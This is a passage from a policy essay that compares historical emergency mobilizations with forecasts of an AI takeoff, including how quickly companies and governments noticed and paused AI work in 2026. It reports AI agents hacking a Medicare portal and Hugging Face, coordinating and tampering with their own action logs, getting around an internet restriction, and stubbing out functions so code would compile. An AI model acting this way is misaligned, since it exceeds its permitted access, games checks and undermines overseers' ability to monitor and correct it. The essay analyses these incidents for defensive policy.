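Most of these efforts succeeded, which is partly why people remember them and recorded their dates. The American crash program against anthrax in the Second World War failed, so it has no deployment interval to list. Suppose ten programs try to make a new vaccine, and three succeed after one, two and three years while seven never do. The successes average two years, but judging by this record, an eleventh program would have a 70% chance of failing.

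The table leaves out countries that were defeated before they could finish mobilizing, such as France. Like Britain, France began ordering American aircraft in 1938, so its effort started as early as the American one in the table. Germany defeated France in June 1940, before most of the new American factories existed. The United States was protected by two oceans and had several more years. Its 65 months look like an achievement because the enemy could not cut them short.

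Some bias runs in the other direction. Historians and public inquiries also study conspicuous delays, so the British lockdown may have been slower than a typical public health order. But the long engineering projects in the table all produced something that worked, so their times are probably optimistic.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Every mobilization in the table would fit inside a slow takeoff, and none would fit inside a fast one. Most current estimates of takeoff length fall in the moderate class, where a two-month mobilization might finish in time but a five-year one would not.

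Later researchers tried to assign probabilities to different takeoff lengths. One of the most detailed attempts is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It measures takeoff from the arrival of an "automated coder" to superintelligence. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

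Between those points, the model's main driver is "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research would take 20% longer than the one before in the model's median case. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

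| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model's probability | Eli Lifland's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland, one of the model's creators, chose the inputs behind the middle column. He then raised both numbers, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and on the wider economy. His figures give about a 30% chance that a takeoff would be over in roughly the time it took to authorize the first COVID-19 vaccine after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. They give a 40% chance that it would last more than three years, longer than Britain needed to get its first five radar stations working.

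The group says the model's inputs are partly guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its creators, trusts it less on takeoff speed than on dates. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time needed to train a new model before its improvements can be used, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One member of the group also gave a 25% probability to a minimum takeoff length of six months, in case real research has slow steps that the model omits. From that update on, the forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that slowed AI development would make the real takeoff longer without proving the forecast wrong.

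The forecast start date also matters, because societies can use the time before it to prepare. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date was about 26 months away, which is shorter than the deployment interval for radar.

### Whether progress would keep accelerating

A takeoff of this kind can happen only if AI's contribution to AI research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether that is already happening. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in human researchers or computing power. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

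Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to reach the threshold. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The August update put the index's growth at about 15 points a year, so a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity by about 3.6 in a year, and a 15% gain would multiply it by about 8. The feedback was therefore well short of the threshold, although they find that it has been strengthening and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

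The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. People who build AI may well overestimate this speedup, which would make the gap larger. AI can also keep improving quickly below the threshold, because companies are still adding computers and staff.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks instead whether the acceleration would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued. He separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. If AI does 95% of the tasks a thousand times faster, the humans doing the other 5% will limit the overall speed. If AI can do every task but its efficiency never improves, a fixed number of computers can run only a fixed number of artificial researchers, while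 ideas keep getting harder to find.

Both kinds therefore have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and a return above 1 means that the effort more than pays for the next round. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. For efficiency the calculation is simply:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

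The first number is the continuous yearly growth rate of efficiency, and the second is that of research staff. A small error in either would push the result below 1.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1, producing an intelligence explosion, in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are noisy. The more useful result may be how strongly the outcome depended on efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

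His calculation holds the number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI fixed. It leaves out possible shortages of computers for experiments or for training new models, so real explosions might be rarer than in his simulations. The 49% also doesn't measure speed, since an acceleration that sustains itself could still take many years to become dramatic.

### Ten times today's pace

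Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress would accelerate once AI has taken over all the work of AI research. Using historical data from three areas of the field, they assume that each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast as today after roughly 17 months, which they round to 1.5 years. At that speed, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

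Their numbers imply a simple formula. Adding up the doublings, however many there are, gives a total of:

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) = 19 months, or 1.58 years

In the equation they use, the pace of progress relative to today is then:

pace = 1 ÷ (1 − t ÷ 1.58)

Here t is the number of years since full automation. The pace is 1 at the start, 1.5 after six months, 2.7 after a year and 10 after about 17 months. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. At 19 months the formula gives infinite progress, which Chan and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has stopped working.

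The amount of progress during a mobilization is the pace added up over its length, which works out as:

progress = 1.58 × ln(pace at the end ÷ pace at the start)

Operation Warp Speed took 210 days (0.575 years) from launch to the first authorized vaccine. If a program of that length began at full automation, the pace of AI progress would rise from 1 to 1.57 times today's during the program, and AI would advance by 1.58 × ln(1.57) = 0.7 years of progress at today's pace. If the program ended just as the pace reached tenfold, it would have begun when the pace was about 2.2 times today's, and AI would advance by 2.4 years. If the pace stayed at tenfold throughout, AI would advance by 5.8 years.

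| Mobilization | Length | Steady pace of today | Starts at full automation | Ends as pace reaches tenfold | Pace stays tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British stay-at-home order, from the international warning | 53 days | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Operation Warp Speed, to first authorization | 210 days | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Operation Warp Speed, to half the population fully vaccinated | About 445 days | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 12.2 |

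*Figures in the last four columns are years of AI progress at today's pace.*

A mobilization that starts on the first day of full automation and finishes within seven months loses little to the acceleration. One that starts ten months later loses more than three times as much. Long recognition and decision intervals are therefore especially harmful here, since a government that spends ten months on them moves a 210-day program from the 0.7 column to the 2.4 column. Radar, war production and SAGE would each have taken longer than the whole 19 months. Anyone who starts such a project has to ask, as the SAGE planners did, whether the threat will still be the same when the project is finished.

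To show what these years mean, Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 the best AI systems could do only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, while in 2026 they could do tasks that take hours or days. That was about three years of progress, some of it from extra computing power, which the formula leaves out. The table also measures only AI progress and assumes that the people building the defense work no faster than they did in 2020.

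### How far to trust the formula

Rounding changes the figures in the table only slightly. If the tenfold pace came at exactly 1.5 years, the 1.58 would become 1.67 and the 2.4 would become 2.5. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) solved the same equation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* and also got 19 months. They got 16.65 months when they treated the 4.5 months as the starting speed instead of the actual length of the first doubling, and using that result would change the 2.4 to about 2.3. They present these dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

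The estimate of how quickly research pays off matters much more. Chan and colleagues subtract a measure of how fast ideas get harder to find (1.01) from a measure of how much extra research labor helps (1.40), and the acceleration comes entirely from the difference of 0.39. With half that difference, the tenfold pace would come after about 32 months instead of 17. For two of the three research areas, the plausible values also include cases in which progress slows over time. In those cases, a 210-day program would span at most about 0.6 years of progress at today's pace.

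The historical data may overstate the gains from better software, because AI companies were adding computing power rapidly in the same years and some of those gains may have depended on it. The formula also ignores any shortage of computers for experiments or of data for training. To reach the tenfold pace, software would have to become about 370 times better on the same hardware, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

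The table may, however, understate how much AI would advance in the early months. The formula starts at today's pace, but companies that had automated all their AI research would probably already be moving faster.

### How long one improvement cycle takes

The formula also treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to make a better model before that model can help make the next one. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can get louder, so the volume rises in steps, each lasting as long as the sound takes to travel back.

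In AI research, improving the software around a model might take seconds, improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips could take decades. The fastest improvements change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out unless the slower ones continue.

Ord proves that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Larger gains from each cycle cannot make up for a fixed minimum cycle length, because only so many cycles fit into a year. Li and colleagues reach a similar result for a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, though growth in their model still becomes faster than exponential. Ord thinks a minimum cycle length is very likely in practice. With such a minimum, if each cycle improved AI by a constant proportion, progress would speed up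 for a while, then settle into fast, steady exponential growth, and finally level off as AI neared some limit.

The ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' model takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more, which is a serious problem for the last part of their curve. Companies might get around this by improving a model without retraining it from the start, or by making training much faster. A single training cycle could also deliver several doublings, so the three months do not rule out a tenfold average pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has direct evidence on how far these workarounds can go.

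With a three-month cycle, only two complete generations of new models would arrive during a 210-day program. If AI advanced in that time by the equivalent of 5.8 years at today's pace, each generation would be nearly three years ahead of the last. Ord points out that such large jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate power.

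## Which conditions would hold in an AI takeoff

Favorable circumstances helped each of the fastest mobilizations. Programmers fixing the Y2K bug had a known deadline and a fault that did not adapt to their repairs. New York in 1947 had a disease with visible symptoms, vaccine in stock and a health commissioner who could act within a day. Operation Warp Speed had ample money, and in spring 2020 most people stayed home willingly. Defenders in an AI takeoff would have some of these advantages, but more of them against an attack on software than against a new virus or AI systems that people can't control.

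### Working without a date

Nobody knows when a takeoff might begin. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project had expected the automated coder, an earlier milestone, only in 2028 and 2030. A legislator who sees such different dates can easily leave the problem to a successor, as managers did with Y2K until the late 1990s.

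Interim deadlines sped up the federal Y2K work, and a government can set those without knowing the final date. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears, with companies reporting how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported that the share of its research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, about five points a month. If it kept rising at that rate, a rule triggered at 50% would take effect about five months after August. That is less than the 210 days Operation Warp Speed took to get its first vaccine authorized.

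Unlike a calendar date, a trigger depends on the companies' own measurements, and a company that wants to avoid the rule has a reason to report a low figure.

A trigger can also be a false alarm. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore favors preparations that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research proves unlikely. That standard would have justified repairing payment systems before 2000 but not checking microwave ovens. It would also rule out some expensive preparations that would matter enormously if the threat were real, so it is more useful for choosing what to do first than for deciding when to stop.

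### Seeing the threat

People outside the AI companies might not see a takeoff begin, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research or do not specify what to report. But several AI incidents did become public in 2026, and their dates show how quickly companies and officials noticed and reacted.

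On 18 June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

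Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing older work after another incident. OpenAI then spent about four weeks preparing a detailed account and sent it to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. It later said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the e-mail on 11 September, told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* indicates that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on the weekend of 19–20 September.

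The other incident began on 11 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026.

| What happened | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI found the Medicare access | 18 June | Mid-August | About 8 weeks |
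| OpenAI told Australia | Mid-August | 10 September | About 4 weeks |
| Services Australia asked OpenAI for details | 10 September | 22 September | 12 days |
| OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI announced a pause in some training | 20 July | 18 August | 29 days |
| OpenAI announced a broader pause after a new incident | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

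In the Medicare case, detection took about eight times as long as the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks allows, and notification took more than 20 times as long. The target suits this kind of incident well, because a one-paragraph warning in August would have taken OpenAI almost no effort. Australia's own systems had not detected the access at all. The delay seems to have done little harm this time, but if AI progress were ten times faster, 84 days would bring as much progress as about 2.3 years does now.

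The Hugging Face attack was much more visible. The victim noticed it, and OpenAI identified the source within nine days. Visible harm probably shortened the recognition interval, so a government should not expect to learn as quickly about AI systems that do nothing conspicuous.

### How quickly the companies paused

The pauses in the table are the clearest case so far of companies slowing their own AI work because of a danger. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates the announcement to 18 August. The pause may have started earlier, so the 29 days are an upper limit.

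Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during faulty tests dating back to April. This first public disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of those tests. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

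OpenAI may have moved faster in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September, and that by 25 September the company had said it would pause most work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, in which case OpenAI took weeks or months. If the first account is right, the company cut its decision interval from up to 29 days to at most five, an improvement similar to Uganda's between its Ebola outbreaks.

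These pauses required no new law, factory or agreement with a rival. A company can stop its own training runs within hours once its leaders decide to. But each pause applied to only one company and came after an incident. A pause also doesn't protect anyone from systems that other companies or attackers are already using.

### A threat that can react

The bomber threat changed over a decade while engineers built SAGE, and the coronavirus took about a year to weaken the first antibody drugs, but an AI agent can change its approach in the middle of a task. Albanese said that the agent in the Medicare case "didn't accept ‘no’ for an answer". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated with each other and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore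 have to check whether the agents altered the evidence, which a virus cannot do.

The agents were trying to complete tasks that people had given them, and nothing in these accounts suggests a lasting plan to resist control. OpenAI could also stop them because they ran on computers it controlled, whereas Britain's defenders in 1940 could not switch off the bombers. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their owners' computers, and companies would then be much less able to stop them. The security of the companies' own computers is therefore unusually important, because it preserves the one advantage that earlier defenders lacked.

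Human attackers also adapt to defenses. A criminal who finds that a bank has repaired one flaw can use AI to look for another. Defenses against some other problems in a takeoff would not provoke this response. If AI reduced demand for accountants, for instance, a program to retrain them would not cause AI to look for a way around it. A government could mobilize against such problems much as agencies repaired computers for Y2K, although the number of people needing help would keep changing.

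### Digital and physical defenses

Chan and colleagues distinguish mostly digital threats from those that depend on the physical world. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defense, so the two might keep pace. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. The order of discoveries could make things worse, for example if AI models that can help design a pathogen arrive before companies have good safeguards against misuse.

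The American COVID-19 vaccination campaign gives a rough idea of how much AI could speed up an emergency response. The United States took about 570 days to go from the virus's published genetic sequence to full vaccination of half the population. Scientists designed Moderna's vaccine in two days, so instant design would have saved at most two days. If AI had also halved the 335 days between the sequence and the first authorization, through better trials and faster factories, the total would have fallen to about 400 days. That is a large gain, but less than a third of the total, because vaccinating people would still have taken almost eight months.

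Physical delays also slow some attackers. A person with an AI-generated design for a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and skill, and may fail if any of these is missing. But an attacker has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to reach millions of people.

The most useful defenses against physical threats are those that work without knowing the threat in advance. Stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen yet. Factories would have to make the masks and air-cleaning equipment beforehand, as British engineers built radar stations before the bombers came. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend funding better medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats now.

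The claim that digital defenses could keep pace is open to doubt. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that human organizations may still slow defenders. After the 2008 DNS repair, suppliers could copy the patch at no cost, but about a third of name servers were still vulnerable a month later.

### Eleven days to port, longer to release

The best recent example of AI speeding up a defensive repair is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Bun was written in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, prevents many such mistakes by rejecting code that contains them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of its Zig code into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. He estimated that three engineers who knew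 the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used.

Before starting, he spent three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns. He then tested the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the busiest point, 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The copies wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first.

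Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that writing the code took about two days and getting the tests to pass took about five. Testing was the bottleneck, as in the federal Y2K work, but AI did much of it this time because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. When asked to make the code compile, some models replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner changed the instructions.

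Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May, but he was not yet confident enough to release it. The team went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults from the translation. Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool, began using the new version on 17 June. Other users could try a test version, but there was still no ordinary release as of 19 July (Willison, 2026).

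| Milestone | Days from start |
|---|---|
| All tests pass and Sumner merges the code | 11 |
| Claude Code uses the new version | 45 |
| Still no ordinary release | 77 |

A model ten times faster could have saved at most ten of those 77 days. Some of the wait was by choice, because the team was also making other improvements, and a translation by hand would have needed a release period too. But 77 days is far less than a year, so the case supports the hope that AI can speed up defense. It also shows that when the writing takes little time, the remaining time goes to people deciding whether they trust the result and then installing it.

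Bun was also an unusually favorable case. Gergely says that repeating the rewrite requires a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. A water company running 20-year-old control software may have none of the three. If its tests are poor, it can use AI to rewrite the software in a week but will have no good way to tell whether the pumps will still work.

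### How long a head start lasts

Many proposals for AI defense would give defenders a head start. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* proposes a standing arrangement to give selected federal defenders new models before or close to their release. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* expresses the hope that AI will let defenders find and repair weaknesses "at machine speed". It also reports that, by most assessments, China already has models with similar abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

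A head start of under a year gives defenders useful time to find flaws but little time to repair them. Open-source maintainers could clear only about a quarter of the backlog in a year at the rate they patched the flaws Anthropic reported in 2026. Defenders also need reliable access to AI models. Gergely notes that US export controls temporarily took the model Sumner had used out of service. A hospital that relied on such a model for its security would have lost it on the same day as everyone else.

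Earlier mobilizations drew on years of prior work. The COVID-19 vaccines designed in 2020, for example, relied on 15 years of mRNA research. The closest equivalent for AI is research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Chan and colleagues say that using AI systems for reliable oversight is an unsolved challenge, and that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

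### Few decision makers

On this condition an AI takeoff looks better than most emergencies, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, whereas thousands of organizations had to repair their own computers for Y2K. Executives from at least eight technology companies attended a White House summit in September 2026, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026). On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials who report to him and his chief of staff.

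A short list speeds up a defense only if the people on it want one. The force's stated task is ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protecting the interests of Americans. Those aims may conflict when a safeguard would slow American companies. The list may also grow. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months. If that gap held during a takeoff, an agreement among a few companies would control the newest abilities for only that long.

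Having too few decision makers can also leave nobody to correct a bad decision. The Air Ministry took that risk when it removed Frederick Lindemann from its radar committee.

Even a small group needs time to think. Forethought imagines a century of technological change compressed into ten years, as if technology kept its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose a response. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

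AI advisers could make some of those minutes more productive by summarizing evidence or comparing options. But a leader who relies on an AI system for advice about AI needs a reason to trust it, and no one can establish one during the crisis. Forethought therefore suggests building such tools before they are needed.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to assess the risks and recommend what the government should do, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026). That is two weeks longer than the 106 days between the declaration of an international COVID-19 emergency and the launch of Operation Warp Speed, and the force will have produced only recommendations. This timeline is reasonable in an ordinary year, but the delay would be harmful after AI research had been fully automated.

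### Money and a Warp Speed for AI

AI companies have plenty of money, and Chan and colleagues note that they are investing a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined. Most of it goes into making AI more capable. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends at least $84 million a year for a federal body that would advise officials and AI companies, which is about 0.5% of what Operation Warp Speed cost. A government could spend that much on an emergency that might not happen, which was not true of war production.

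In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed that the government set clear goals and tests, fund several ambitious projects, and coordinate computing power and security, with the goal of building an AI researcher that compresses ten years of progress into one. He was certain that with the right effort, reaching this goal would take a year.

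Laye's program would speed up AI development, not the defenses against AI's dangers. It would also bring forward the tenfold pace at which defenders have the least time. The case for paying companies early was strong in 2020 because vaccine makers gained little from hurrying. AI companies gain a great deal from hurrying, so the public would be paying for speed that competition already provides.

The stronger argument for Laye's program is that a rival country might reach the same point first. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, answers that "an AGI race is a suicide race", where AGI means AI that can match people at most mental work. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, sets this reply beside a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect any state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence to provoke sabotage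 by its rivals, including attacks on data centers. If so, a crash program could create a new emergency. Neither reply is evidence that a rival would stop if the United States did.

A Warp Speed program for defense is easier to justify. IFP proposes a national "sprint" to keep foreign governments from stealing the files that contain a trained model, and Laye shares this worry about espionage. Private companies underinvest in this protection because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. By Alex Tabarrok's conditions, money helps most where the science is known. Securing buildings and computers comes fairly close to meeting that condition, and so does making masks or vaccines with known methods. Controlling an AI system much more capable than its operators doesn't meet it, so more money might still pay for research, but nobody could promise a result in ten months.

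### What the public could do

In spring 2020, households could protect themselves by staying home, without waiting for the government. Most AI risks have no obvious equivalent. People can install updates and use two-factor authentication, which would help against ordinary cyberattacks, but avoiding AI products at home would not stop a company from automating its own research.

If an AI-designed disease spread, public compliance would matter as much as it did in 2020. Experience with COVID-19 could make compliance easier, since many people have worked from home before, but people who resented the earlier restrictions might refuse new ones.

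For most other AI dangers, it is companies and governments that need to comply. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Asked the next day about slowing down or stricter rules, Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." Companies can agree on a danger much faster than a society does, but when political leaders reject the warning, a company can more easily drop its promises if a competitor gets ahead.

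### If AI spreads slowly

Much of this pessimism assumes that a powerful AI system would change the world soon after someone built it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute that in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because it depends on how fast people and institutions change. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

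On this view, governments would have time to notice and correct problems, as they have with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than prepare for one sudden takeoff. Chan and colleagues take a takeoff far more seriously but accept part of the argument. They write that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. AI might also surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more warning.

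The argument is weaker for research inside the AI companies, which can use a better model in their own work almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and the attack did not depend on customers adopting them.

Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. Suppose attackers take one month to start using a new AI tool, and hospitals take two years to buy, test and install the defensive version. The hospitals are exposed for 23 months. If AI halved both times, they would still be exposed for about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers have limits too, and that software companies have long used automated tools to find their own flaws first. That reply fits the best-run companies, which can repair their own products for everyone, better than it fits the organizations that have to install the repairs.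 Regulations that sensibly slow the use of AI in hospitals also do not apply to criminals.

Slow diffusion therefore protects most against changes that need many employers to cooperate, such as job losses, and much less against harm that one company's system or one attacker can cause alone.
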